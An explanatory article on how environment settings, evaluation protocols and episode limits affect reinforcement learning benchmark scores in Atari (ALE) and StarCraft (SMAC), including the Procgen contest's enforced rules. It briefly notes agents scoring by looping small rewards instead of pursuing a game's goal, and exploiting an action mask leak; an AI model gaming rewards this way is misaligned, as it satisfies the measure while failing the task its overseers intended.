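# Fair Comparison in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks: Environment Settings, Evaluation Protocols and Episode Limits

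## What a benchmark score depends on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error, with numerical rewards as its feedback. The environment is the game or simulator the agent acts in, along with the software that passes it images and points. To find out whether one learning method beats another, researchers run both on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a common way of keeping score. The comparison is valid only if both agents faced the same environment and were measured in the same way, and often they were not. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research on a popular collection of Atari games and found hundreds of papers and many distinct ways of testing. It noted that researchers frequently ignored these differences when comparing results.

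### The loop, in one game

In Breakout, a 1978 game for the Atari 2600 console, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Under Atari's rules, each brick is worth 1, 4 or 7 points depending on its colour, the player gets five balls, and the maximum score is 864, for clearing two walls.

An agent plays the same game through software. On each turn, it receives an observation and picks an action. According to the *Breakout* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software, the observation is a colour image of the screen, 210 by 160 pixels, and there are four actions (do nothing, fire, right, left). The software carries out the action, advances the game and returns a new image and a reward, which in Atari games is normally the number of points gained since the last image. Breaking a green brick gives a reward of 4, but on most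 turns nothing breaks and the reward is 0.

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and learning means changing the policy to collect more reward. An episode is one play of the game, from a reset to the end or a cut-off. In Breakout, an episode normally ends when the fifth ball drops past the paddle. The score is the sum of all the rewards in the episode, so an agent that breaks ten blue bricks and two red ones scores 24. Machado and colleagues caution that a high score does not by itself show progress in AI, since in some games an agent can gain points by repeating a loop of small rewards without ever attempting what a human player would call the goal.

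Even in a game as simple as Breakout, researchers must decide whether the agent has to serve the ball itself. The ball is not served until the player presses fire, and if the agent never presses it, the game gives no reward and never ends. Many research teams therefore add a few lines of code that serve the ball for the agent, while others leave the agent to discover the button, and both report the result as a Breakout score.

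### The decision problem behind the game

Theorists write such a loop down as a Markov decision process. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, defines it by five parts, which for Breakout come out roughly like this:

- the states: every situation the game can be in (where the ball and the paddle are, which way the ball is moving, which bricks still stand, how many balls remain);
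- the actions open to the agent;
- the start states: the situations in which an episode can begin, each with its probability;
- the rewards: how many points each action brings in each state;
- the transitions: for each state and action, the probability of every state that could come next.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If the agent sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable. Breakout is partially observable when the agent gets one still image at a time, because a single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

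The software follows this scheme closely. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used interface in which the "reset" command draws a start state and returns the first observation, and the "step" command takes an action, draws the next state and returns a new observation and a reward. Any setting that changes what those two commands do therefore changes the decision process itself. Castro complains that researchers state their algorithms in terms of such a process and then test them on benchmarks without specifying precisely which process the benchmark's settings define.

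Take frame skip, the number of screen images (frames) for which the software repeats each action the agent chooses. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and with the usual frame skip of four the agent makes 15 decisions a second. Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, put the effect exactly: repeating every action *d* times in one decision process is equivalent to playing a second process with no repetition. Write *T* for the table of transition probabilities under a given action, *R* for that action's rewards, and γ for the discount, a number usually a little below 1 by which most agents shrink a reward for each step they must wait for it. In the second process the transitions become *T*ᵈ, the discount becomes γᵈ, and the reward for one decision becomes

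*R* + γ*TR* + γ²*T*²*R* + … + γᵈ⁻¹*T*ᵈ⁻¹*R*,

which is what the agent collects, on average, while the action repeats. The best policy for the second process may be worse than the best for the original, because the agent cannot react between decisions. It may also be easier to learn, because there are fewer decisions between the start of the game and its end.

The action set determines which inputs the agent can choose from. An Atari joystick with its button allows 18 inputs, but by default the software offers only those that have an effect in the game, so Breakout has four. If a researcher enables all 18, the agent has to learn which ones are useful.

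The Atari console is deterministic, so every episode of a game opens identically by default. To vary the start, researchers commonly have the software do nothing for a random number of turns, up to 30, before the agent takes over. This changes the starting state in games that are already moving, but does little or nothing in Breakout, where the screen stays still until the serve.

The rule for ending an episode changes the environment's transitions. Some software ends the episode whenever the agent loses a life, so an episode of Breakout lasts one ball instead of the original game's five. Time limits can also change which policy is best. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a toy problem. The agent starts in a safe place, where it can wait for no reward or jump into a trap. Jumping gives a reward of 1, but every later step in the trap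 gives a reward of -1. Without a time limit, the penalties accumulate, so the agent should never jump. If the episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the agent should wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before any penalty. An agent that cannot tell how much time remains cannot learn to do this, and the best it can do is never jump.

Castro measured two of these effects with DQN, the deep-learning agent whose Atari results drew wide attention in 2015. Changing the action set, or ending the episode when a life was lost, could greatly change its performance even though the algorithm was otherwise the same. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in Demon Attack with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that takes in images and text. The model averaged 70 points when each run lasted until the game was over, and 41 when each run lasted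 exactly 30 seconds. In Phoenix the average rose from 171 to 198 under the 30-second rule, though that gap is small beside the variation between runs. The 30-second rule suited the benchmark because a model could otherwise lengthen its own test by playing for survival. It also means that the scores are for a different problem from the one in most earlier Atari papers.

### The Arcade Learning Environment and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

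Nearly all of those Atari papers use the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). ALE is built around Stella, an emulator that imitates the old console closely enough to run its original games. ALE adds a layer that reads the points off each game and detects when the game is over. Its creators chose Atari because professional designers had made the games for human players, so researchers could not tailor the tasks to their own methods. The standard suite has about 60 games, though the software now supports more than 100. The aim is an agent that scores well across many of them without special knowledge of any.

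*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents SMAC, a test of teamwork that uses the battles from the strategy game StarCraft II without the economy and base-building. Each of the 14 scenarios pits a small team against an army that follows the game's built-in script, and a separate agent controls each unit on the team. An agent can see only nine units away and shoot only six, so it has to move closer before it can fire, and it cannot tell a dead teammate from one that is out of sight. The measure is the win rate, the share of battles in which the team destroys the whole enemy army. A battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat.

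The score also depends on the episode limit, because a battle that runs out of time counts as a loss. In one SMAC scenario, three ranged units must lead five stronger enemies around the map for 100 steps or more, shooting as they retreat, and a tighter limit would turn some of their victories into losses. "The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge", the paper that introduced SMAC, asks researchers to leave the limit and every other part of the test environment unchanged.

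Researchers still use SMAC alongside a successor, SMACv2. SMAC keeps the units and their opening positions fixed on each map. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SMACv2 as drawing them at random for each episode. The two decision processes therefore have different start states, and a win rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to the win rate on the other.

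### The game, the wrappers and the rules

Two papers can differ at any of three layers. The lowest layer is the game, together with the emulator or engine that runs it and that program's options. ALE has options for game difficulty and maximum episode length. StarCraft II comes in numbered versions, and *Escaping Local Views* (2026) specifies version 4.10 for its SMAC experiments.

ALE's options also include a default cap of 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play.

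Wrappers are short pieces of code between the game and the agent that alter observations, actions, rewards or episode ends. A typical set shrinks the screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels, adds the do-nothing actions at the start and serves the ball. Popular libraries have different defaults. According to Castro, a lost life ends the episode in Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL but not in Gymnasium or Dopamine, so two researchers who each kept the default settings may have trained on different problems.

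Settings in different layers can also compound. If the game software and a wrapper each repeat every action four times, one decision covers 16 frames, and decisions and frames are no longer interchangeable as measures of experience. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) trained for 10 million decisions and compared against baselines trained for 50 million, but the number of raw frames was similar.

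A benchmark score also depends on the evaluation protocol, the rules for training, testing and reporting. These rules set how long the agent trains, how many times the researchers repeat the run, and which episodes they include in the average score. Two papers can use the same game and wrappers but follow different protocols.

### Training conditions and test conditions

An agent's training and evaluation can use different settings. In the original ALE experiments, each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and its score came from 500 more played with learning switched off. The DQN researchers ended training episodes when the agent lost a life, to teach it to avoid losing lives, but tested it on whole games. They also clipped every reward to −1, 0 or 1 during training, so an agent learning Breakout received the same reward for a 7-point brick as for a 1-point brick, although the reported score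 counted the full points.

SMAC similarly separates training from testing. During training, agents may pool their observations and use a view of the whole map, but during testing each agent must rely on its own past observations and actions. Castro applies the same principle to the discount factor, which researchers may vary in training but must hold constant when evaluating the agents they compare.

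A mismatch in test settings alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A plays Breakout aggressively, scoring 60 points a minute, and loses its last ball after six minutes. Agent B plays safely, scoring 20 points a minute, and never loses a ball. One laboratory stops every episode after five minutes, the limit in the original ALE experiments, and finds that A beats B by 300 points to 100. Another uses ALE's current default of half an hour and finds that B beats A by 600 points to 360.

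| Episode limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (18,000 frames) | 300 | 100 |
| 30 minutes (108,000 frames) | 360 | 600 |

The first laboratory reports that A is three times as good as B, and the second reports that B beats A by 240 points. With these numbers, the ranking flips at 18 minutes, when B, which scores slowly, reaches the 360 points A had when its game ended.

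## How Atari scores became hard to compare

Since 2013, researchers have tested agents on Atari games under at least five different evaluation protocols. Most of the changes had sensible reasons. Scores became hard to compare when researchers put results from several protocols in one table, where a difference between two columns may come from the agents or from the protocols.

### The first protocol, 2013

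Bellemare and colleagues published ALE together with a way of testing agents. Their agents chose from all 18 joystick inputs every five frames, or 12 times a second. ALE could already supply a shorter list of the inputs that matter in each game, but none of their experiments used it. Such a list is game-specific knowledge, which the benchmark was designed to test agents without.

An episode ended at game over or after five minutes of play. The time limit was meant for a few games such as Tennis, where an agent can avoid ever losing a point by refusing to serve. The published score for a game was the average over 30 runs, each with 5,000 training episodes and 500 test episodes.

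The protocol also limited how far researchers could tailor a method to the test. Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their agents' settings on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders), then tested the agents on 50 others drawn at random from 123 suitable titles. An agent built on DISCO, a method for picking out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the rest, so results from the tuning games alone would have overstated its performance.

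Training agents for a fixed number of episodes was a weak rule because it did not guarantee them equal practice. In many games, a better player survives longer, so its episodes contain more frames. Under the five-minute limit, 5,000 episodes could total 90 million frames, or far fewer for an agent that kept dying early.

### DQN's rules, 2015

In 2015 a DeepMind team published DQN in *Nature*, changing the protocol as well as the algorithm. DQN acted every four frames and chose only from ALE's shorter list of actions. Losing a life ended an episode in training but not in testing, and every episode began with a random number of do-nothing actions, a practice that later became common. The team kept the five-minute limit on episodes.

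They trained one agent per game for 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play, and tested it every 4 million frames. They then reported the average score of the best checkpoint (saved copy of the agent) over 30 episodes.

Some of these changes improved on the 2013 rules. Counting frames gives every agent the same amount of practice, and the random openings addressed a flaw in ALE, whose determinism let an agent get a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses. Other changes gave agents help that earlier ones didn't have. Two of ALE's creators, Marc Bellemare and Joel Veness, also co-wrote the DQN paper, so unfamiliarity with the original rules doesn't explain the changes.

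Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, objected to three of DQN's choices. The first was reporting a single run, which doesn't show how much the result would vary if the team trained the agent again. The second was reporting the best checkpoint, which hides agents that learn well and then collapse, as many runs of their own agent did in Up 'n Down. The third was using the short list of inputs and the life signal, which are game-specific hints in a benchmark meant for general ability.

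### Why authors copied old scores

A clean comparison between a new method and DQN required running DQN again under the same rules, but few groups had the computing power to do so. Liang and colleagues timed DQN at about 20 frames a second on an ordinary processor, a third of the speed at which people play. At that rate, 200 million frames take almost four months. At the 330 frames a second they cite for a graphics processor, one game takes a week, so running all 49 games in the DQN paper once takes nearly a year of processor time. Researchers therefore ran their own method and copied the scores for other methods from earlier papers.

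Liang and colleagues showed how little a careful author could do about this. They had a much cheaper method, Blob-PROST, which feeds hand-designed features of the screen into a simple linear learner, and they ran it 24 times on each game. To come closer to DQN's conditions they adopted the 200 million frames, the random openings and the short list of inputs. They did not use the life signal, they kept a frame skip of five, and they tested the agent as it stood at the end of training. They concluded that a principled comparison was "essentially impossible" and offered three rough ones in its place:

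- a randomly chosen Blob-PROST run beat DQN's published score 41% of the time;
- the middle run of the 24 beat it in 21 of 49 games, or 43%;
- the best run of the 24 beat it in 32 of 49 games, or 65%.

Blob-PROST comes out somewhat behind DQN or clearly ahead of it, depending on the measure. The third measure favors Blob-PROST, which had 24 attempts at each game while DQN had one, and Liang and colleagues reported it only to indicate what the method could achieve. The same paper also lists, with a warning, scores from an agent trained for 10,000 episodes beside those of the paper's own agent, which was trained for 5,000.

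Meanwhile, the DQN protocol had split into two versions. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) introduced Gorila, a version of DQN that trains on many machines at once, and tested it in two ways. The first was DQN's own procedure, in which episodes open with do-nothing actions and last at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes. In the second, the agent took over at 100 starting points per game, drawn from a human professional's play, and could continue until frame 108,000, or half an hour, including the time the human had already played. Later papers often reported results for both "no-op starts" and "human starts". In 2016 OpenAI's Gym, a popular toolkit for running such experiments, added another kind of randomness by making each action last for a random number of frames.

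Laboratories' copies of the software also diverged. Towers, Terry and Kwiatkowski (2024), in *Gymnasium v1.0*, report that OpenAI built Gym's Atari games on its own copy of ALE, called Atari-Py, which missed fixes made to the original. DeepMind modified ALE heavily for its own use and published only some of the changes. Two laboratories could therefore use all the same reported settings and still run different versions of ALE.

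### A workshop and a proposed standard

Researchers first discussed the need for common rules in 2015, at a workshop on general competency in video games held during the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). There, Hausknecht and Stone showed that an agent that had memorised its moves did much worse under mild randomness, and Braylan and colleagues argued that frame skip was itself a powerful setting. In June of that year, a new release of ALE added an option to repeat actions at random, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026).

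Machado and colleagues, who included three of ALE's four creators, turned the discussion into a proposal, published as a preprint in 2017 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018. They considered many of the differences between protocols harmless on their own, and said that researchers compared mismatched results partly because of the burden of re-running old methods.

Their answer on randomness was sticky actions. At every frame the environment repeats the agent's previous action, with a probability of 0.25, in place of the one the agent has just chosen. An agent that plays from memory soon loses its place, while one that watches the screen can adjust. Their other recommendations were:

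- end episodes only at game over, ignoring lost lives;
- count training in frames, including the skipped ones;
- tune a method on some games and evaluate it on others;
- report the average over the last episodes of training, at several points along the way, with no separate test phase and no choice of checkpoint.

In their own experiments they gave agents all 18 inputs, used a frame skip of five and kept the five-minute limit, mostly returning to the 2013 protocol. The scoring rule is newer and can change a result a great deal. In their Breakout runs, DQN averaged 75 points after 50 million frames and only 35 after 200 million, so reporting the best stage of training instead of the last would about double the published score.

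Machado and colleagues also tried to remove the reason for copying baselines from mismatched sources. They ran DQN five times and Blob-PROST 24 times on 60 games and released the full learning curves, so that other researchers could take a baseline at whatever training length they needed. Because both methods ran under the same rules, Machado and colleagues could also make the comparison that Liang and colleagues had been unable to make, and they found that each method won in the same number of games.

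The proposal did not take hold at once. Later in 2017, in *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues combined six improvements to DQN into one agent, which became the method later work tried to beat. They kept the DQN tradition of a short input list, a life signal during training and the best checkpoint. They tested that checkpoint over 200 episodes, from both kinds of start, and the episode limit was now half an hour. Their results tables put previously published scores for DQN and three of its successors beside their own scores for Rainbow. Readers had to go back to the original papers to find the rules behind the copied scores.

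### SABER, 2019

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, accepted the 2017 recommendations and added the episode limit, which they considered missing. Machado and colleagues had set a five-minute limit in an appendix without discussing it, while most papers at the time allowed 30 minutes. In an easy game where the agent never dies, that difference alone multiplies the score by about six.

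Toromanoff and colleagues' benchmark, SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning), effectively removes the limit on episode length. An episode may run for 100 hours, but it stops if the agent goes five minutes without any reward, because some games can freeze and never end. SABER keeps all 18 inputs, sticky actions and the ban on life information from 2017. It does not prescribe a frame skip, and Toromanoff and colleagues followed Rainbow in using four. They report the average score over 100 consecutive training episodes after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, and they use human world records as the human reference instead of the usual test player's scores.

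Even on faster hardware, training one agent on one game still took about a week on one graphics processor, and all 61 games took more than a year. The study was therefore limited to five runs on 14 of the games and a single run on the others. When Rainbow was re-run under the 2017 rules, its scores fell well short of the published ones.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) made a third proposal two years later. It endorses the full set of inputs, the game-over rule and scores taken from training, citing both earlier standards, but sets the episode limit at 30 minutes. By then, the published recommendations included three different limits.

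### The protocols side by side

The last row of this table gives the current defaults of ALE's "v5" environments, the versions a user gets today without changing any settings.

| Protocol | Frame skip | Action set | Life signal in training | Randomness | Episode limit | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, 2013 | 5 | All 18 | Not used | None | 5 minutes | Average of 500 test episodes after training; 30 runs |
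| DQN, 2015 | 4 | Minimal | Lost life ends episode | Up to 30 do-nothing actions at the start | 5 minutes | Best checkpoint, 30 test episodes; 1 run |
| Rainbow, 2017 | 4 | Minimal | Lost life ends episode | Do-nothing starts; human starts, reported separately | 30 minutes | Best checkpoint, 200 test episodes |
| Machado and colleagues, 2017 | 5 | All 18 | Not used | Sticky actions, 0.25 | 5 minutes | Last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames; 5 or 24 runs |
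| SABER, 2019 | 4, following Rainbow | All 18 | Not used | Sticky actions, 0.25 | 100 hours, or 5 minutes without reward | 100 consecutive training episodes at the same four points; 1 run, or 5 on 14 games |
| ALE v5 defaults, 2026 | 4 | Minimal | Off | Sticky actions, 0.25 | 30 minutes | Left to the researcher |

No two rows have the same settings in every column. Rainbow and the 2017 standard, which appeared in the same year, differ in every column. Even the two reform proposals, from 2017 and 2019, differ on frame skip and the episode limit. The v5 row has the same frame skip, short input list and 30-minute limit as Rainbow, and the same sticky actions and treatment of lives as the reform proposals.

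### What researchers kept and what they dropped

Sticky actions, the reformers' clearest success, are now ALE's default, at the probability Machado and colleagues chose. DQN's random openings are also still in use. Castro lists them as the default in Gymnasium, Dopamine and the wrappers that Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL share, so agents trained with standard tools today often face both kinds of randomness.

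The advice to use the full action set had less influence. Dopamine, Google's library of reference agents, followed nearly all of the 2017 advice when it came out in 2018 but did not use the full action set, as Toromanoff and colleagues noted. ALE's maintainers at first gave the v5 environments all 18 actions and a frame skip of five. In February 2022 they went back to the minimal set and a frame skip of four "to align with the post-DQN literature", according to the release notes. The notes for later releases, up to version 0.12.0 in May 2026, list no further change to either default.

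Sticky actions probably caught on more than the full action set partly because they did less damage to the scores of agents like DQN. In Machado and colleagues' experiments, they crippled an agent that relied on memorised moves but barely affected DQN, so researchers could adopt them without lowering their scores much. The full set gives the agent eighteen actions, most of them useless in a simple game, so it has more to learn and its results move away from a decade of published scores. By 2025, researchers were using the full set to make tasks harder. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025), for example, uses it to supply the redundant actions that its method has to learn to filter out.

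The rule on lives was only partly adopted, because popular libraries still differ on whether a lost life ends an episode. Castro also finds that researchers now less often follow the 2013 paper's practice of tuning methods on one group of games and evaluating them on another. Training for 200 million frames became standard, although many papers now use far fewer.

A paper that cites the 2017 standard may still depart from it. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) state that they use the environment settings of Machado and colleagues, and Machado is an author of both papers. They use sticky actions, all 18 inputs and the game-over rule. But they use a frame skip of four, let episodes last up to 30 minutes, and measure performance in separate test phases after every million frames of training. Their reference to the settings of Machado and colleagues is therefore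 enough to fill in only three of the six columns in the table here.

They avoided the older mistake of copying the baseline's scores by running both their method and the baseline, Double DQN (a 2015 refinement of DQN), on 57 games with five seeds each. They report 2 to 3.5 days of GPU time per run, so the baseline alone would take between one and a half and three years of GPU time. Many GPUs can share the work, but the total is still more than many groups have available.

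Papers from the second half of 2026 show the same mixture. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn a game from video examples, gives each Atari game its own list of actions, from 3 in Freeway to 18 in nine of the games. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), which reports experiments on Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, uses sticky actions with probability 0.25 in some runs and no sticky actions in others, so a reader has to check the setting for each run.

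## What benchmark maintainers forbid and why

Samvelyan and colleagues tried to keep SMAC scores comparable. Appendix B of the paper that introduced the benchmark lists what researchers must not change in the environment used to evaluate policies: the observation and state spaces, the action space, the game mechanics, the frame skip, the map files, the difficulty of the computer opponent and the episode limits. Each of these affects what the agents must learn to win.

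### What each setting does in a battle

Each SMAC agent receives a list of numbers giving the distance, direction, health, shield and type of every unit within a range of nine. The list also gives the last actions of teammates in view, and the height and walkability of the ground at eight nearby points. If a researcher raised the sight range, each agent would know more about the fight its teammates are in, and the team would have less need to learn to cooperate without that knowledge. Agents may use the state, a separate summary of the whole map, only in training. It includes the position of every unit and the time until each ally can fire again.

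An agent can move in one of four directions, attack a particular enemy, or stop, which gives it between 7 and 70 possible actions depending on the scenario. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) points out that the shooting limit of six, which makes agents walk closer before they fire, restricts when they can order an attack, not how far their weapons can reach. In StarCraft II, a unit told to attack something out of range walks up to it automatically. With a limit of nine, agents could order the attack as soon as they saw an enemy, and the game would handle the approach. The game already does this over the last few steps for Zealots, which fight hand to hand.

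The rule on game mechanics protects a change the SMAC team made. In the ordinary game, an idle unit fights back without an order when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted the agents to discover such tactics, so they made copies of the units with this reflex switched off and gave them only to the agents' side. A researcher who rebuilt a map with ordinary units would give the agents a competent defence they had not learned.

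The map files also fix the terrain and the two armies. In the scenario called corridor, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings and have to block a narrow passage to avoid being surrounded. A wider passage would make the tactic useless. Even one extra soldier can matter. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested several methods on two scenarios that differ by a single enemy Zealot. One version of their own method, MAPPO, won 96.9% of battles against the smaller army and 63.3% against the larger. QMIX, a popular method from 2018, went from 88.3% to 82.8%. MAPPO was ahead by about 9 points against the smaller army and behind by about 20 against the larger, although its results against the larger army varied widely between runs.

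A longer frame skip hurts most in battles where agents must keep shooting and retreating. SMAC's episode limit counts agent steps, so doubling the frame skip would also double the playing time allowed before a battle times out and counts as a defeat.

The opponent's difficulty may matter least. Samvelyan and colleagues set it to level 7, "very difficult". Their next sentence seems to say that the level strongly affects how the enemy controls its units, but the "however" in that sentence makes sense only if a "not" is missing. Keeping the level fixed has no downside under either reading.

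The list omits the reward function and the version of StarCraft II. Samvelyan and colleagues encourage researchers to keep the default reward, which rewards damage, kills and victory, but they also supply an alternative that gives only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Since the published score is the win rate, the choice affects how agents learn but not how they are scored. As for the game version, researchers evaluated QMIX and MAPPO on different versions, according to *Imagine, Initialize, and Explore* (2024).

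### Why the rule covers small changes

A win rate depends on both the agent and the environment, so a ranking in one environment may not hold in another. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the best version of MAPPO equalled or beat QMIX on all 23 SMAC maps. When Ellis and colleagues ran both methods on SMACv2, QMIX generally did better, by a wide margin in two scenarios. The environment may not explain the whole reversal, because the two teams used different implementations and MAPPO was still improving in several scenarios when training stopped.

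Small changes to the environment also add up. Suppose one team widens the sight range and gains three points of win rate. A second team builds on its code, lengthens the episode limit and gains three more. A third team builds on that, weakens the opponent and gains another three. The published win rate is now nine points higher, even if none of the three learning methods is better than the original.

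Readers cannot correct for the change by subtracting those nine points. The same change can affect methods very differently, as when the extra Zealot lowered one method's score by 34 points and another's by 6, so no general correction exists. The remedy is to rerun the older method under the new settings. Samvelyan and colleagues report that one training run takes 8 to 16 hours on a graphics card, and they use five runs per scenario, so repeating one method on all 14 scenarios would take 560 to 1,120 hours.

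Some changes do damage by giving agents information that the task is meant to withhold, and that information can leak through a part of the software that looks harmless. Ellis and colleagues found an example while building the extended partial observability challenge, a harder variant of SMACv2. In this variant, only the first agent to spot an enemy is guaranteed to see it afterwards, so the team has to find a way to share what each member knows.

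SMAC also gives each agent a mask that lists its currently valid actions, and an attack is valid only if the enemy is in range. With the mask in place, hiding the enemies made little difference to the win rate. Ellis and colleagues think that agents learned to always prefer attacking and relied on the mask to rule out impossible attacks. When they removed the mask, hiding the enemies made a larger difference.

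### Training together and fighting alone

Under the rule, agents may pool their observations, use the state of the whole map and share neural network parameters during training, but in testing each agent must rely only on what it has seen and done itself. Researchers still work this way. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for example, keeps the sight range of nine and withholds the global state at test time.

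In QMIX, each agent has a network that estimates the value of its possible actions from its own observations. A mixing network that also receives information about the whole map combines these estimates into a value for the team, and training adjusts all the networks together. In a test battle, the agents need only their own networks.

MAPPO is a harder case because it uses an altered state, and benchmark maintainers forbid changes to the state space. It trains an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, and the critic is needed only during training.

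Yu and colleagues found that SMAC's own state was a poor input for the critic. It describes every unit on the map but omits facts about the particular agent under evaluation, such as its identity, the moves and attacks open to it, and its distances from the others. They tried several replacements:

- a concatenation of all the agents' observations, which became very long on maps with many agents and worked badly;
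- SMAC's state joined to the agent's own observation, which they call the agent-specific global state;
- the same combination with the duplicated information removed.

The last two performed strongly, while SMAC's unaltered state fell behind on the harder maps.

This alteration follows the rule. Samvelyan and colleagues forbid changes to the environment used for evaluating policies, and the critic isn't used in evaluation. The critic's new input also contains only the global state and one agent's observation, both of which the rule allows in training. If Yu and colleagues had given the same input to the actor, they would have broken the rule, because every unit would then have access to the position and health of every enemy on the map during evaluation.

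An allowed change can still make a comparison unequal. MAPPO's critic, for example, had a richer input than the mixing network in ordinary QMIX, so Yu and colleagues also ran a version of QMIX whose mixing network received the state and all the agents' observations. They tested IPPO too, a variant of their method whose critic sees only what the agent sees. On the map where six Hydralisks face eight Zealots, QMIX won 9.4% of battles, IPPO 84.4% and the best MAPPO 88.3%, so the extra information accounts for little of MAPPO's lead there. On the largest map, with 27 Marines against 30, IPPO won 69.5% and MAPPO 93.8%, which suggests that the critic's input mattered much more. A paper therefore needs to describe the critic's input even though the rule permits it.

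The rule also concerns only the environment used for evaluation, so it does not clearly stop a researcher from training agents on easier battles and testing them on the official ones. Whether that is fair depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Easier training battles may be a legitimate part of the method if the goal is to measure how well agents fight in the end, but they are part of the test if the goal is to measure how quickly agents learn.

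### Rules that a server enforces

SMAC relies on researchers to follow its rule and report what they did. Some do so carefully. For example, *AIR* (2024), which proposes a method for exploration in teams of agents, gives both the opponent's level and the exact build of StarCraft II. But readers of a less careful paper cannot know whether the researchers changed the settings.

Competition organisers can check that teams follow the rules. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 contest on AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The contest used Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Teams submitted code, and the organisers ran the training and testing on their own machines. They allowed 8 million steps and two hours on one graphics card, and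 rejected agents that teams had already trained. They also built four games that no team ever saw. In the first full round, one of these hidden games counted for half the score, so tuning a method to the public games was not enough to win.

The organisers did not at first override every setting that could give an agent an unfair advantage. When the_raven_chaser, in *Several questions about the competition*, asked which settings to submit, an organiser replied that teams could train with any they liked, and that the organisers would override five of them at test time. Those five did not include an option that paints the player's velocity into the top left corner of the screen. Without it, an agent would have to work out the velocity from several images. An entrant later noticed identical marks in that corner in the test videos of the top six teams. The organisers said that teams were not supposed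 to change such values and promised to override them from the next update.

AIcrowd's *FAQ* for the following round lists ten game settings, besides the game's name, that the organisers reset to fixed values in both training and testing. Velocity marks were off, and teams could no longer change the difficulty, backgrounds or choice of levels. One participant, who had got better results by switching on an option, asked why the organisers overrode it. The answer was that the competition measured learning algorithms, and that changing the game's options was irrelevant to that.

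Teams could still use wrappers. In bob_wei's thread *Rllib custom env*, the organisers agreed to accept any wrapper that sat on top of the official version of the game. A wrapper could show the agent several recent images at once, so that it could learn to read speed from them. This is a fair way to get the information in the velocity marks, because the agent has to extract it from what it sees. When another entrant worried that a wrapper could secretly change the game's settings, an organiser replied that the server forced the settings on the game itself, underneath any wrapper.

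The server did not enforce the step budget in the same way. Instead, the organisers read the code by hand and disqualified submissions that went over. AIcrowd's *Timesteps budget when using frameskip* explains that the 8 million steps referred to the underlying game, so an agent with a frame skip of 2 could make only 4 million decisions. The training software counted steps at the outermost wrapper, so teams had to lower the limit in their own configuration. A team that left it at 8 million would have used 16 million steps of the game.

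Central control took a lot of computing time. In the final evaluation, the organisers trained the entries of ten teams on 20 games, three times for each of two tracks, which came to 1,200 training runs and up to 2,400 hours on a graphics card. It also restricted the teams, whose code had to work with one particular training library, and the organisers discarded any edits to the supplied training script. One participant lost about five submissions before learning that the server set aside memory for recording videos. A competition with a deadline can manage this, but SMAC had more than 600 citations by the time Ellis and colleagues wrote, and retraining every method in that literature on a central server would be a much larger job.

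### The objection that fixed settings freeze mistakes

A ban on changes also preserves the environment's flaws. In about 7% of the levels in Jumper, one of the Procgen games, the player starts on top of an enemy or the goal, so the episode ends after one step whatever the agent does. Procgen's maintainers have chosen not to fix this because a fix would make published results harder to reproduce.

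SMAC's flaws are more serious. Ellis and colleagues report that newer methods win nearly every battle in most scenarios, which makes it hard to tell which method is better, and that agents can win some scenarios largely from memory. When many groups spend years tuning methods for the same few battles, the methods may improve at those battles without improving at teamwork in general. Ellis and colleagues call this "community-wide overfitting" and recommend testing on several benchmarks where possible. A strict ban could also prevent useful experiments, such as changing agents' sight range to find out how much they depend on it.

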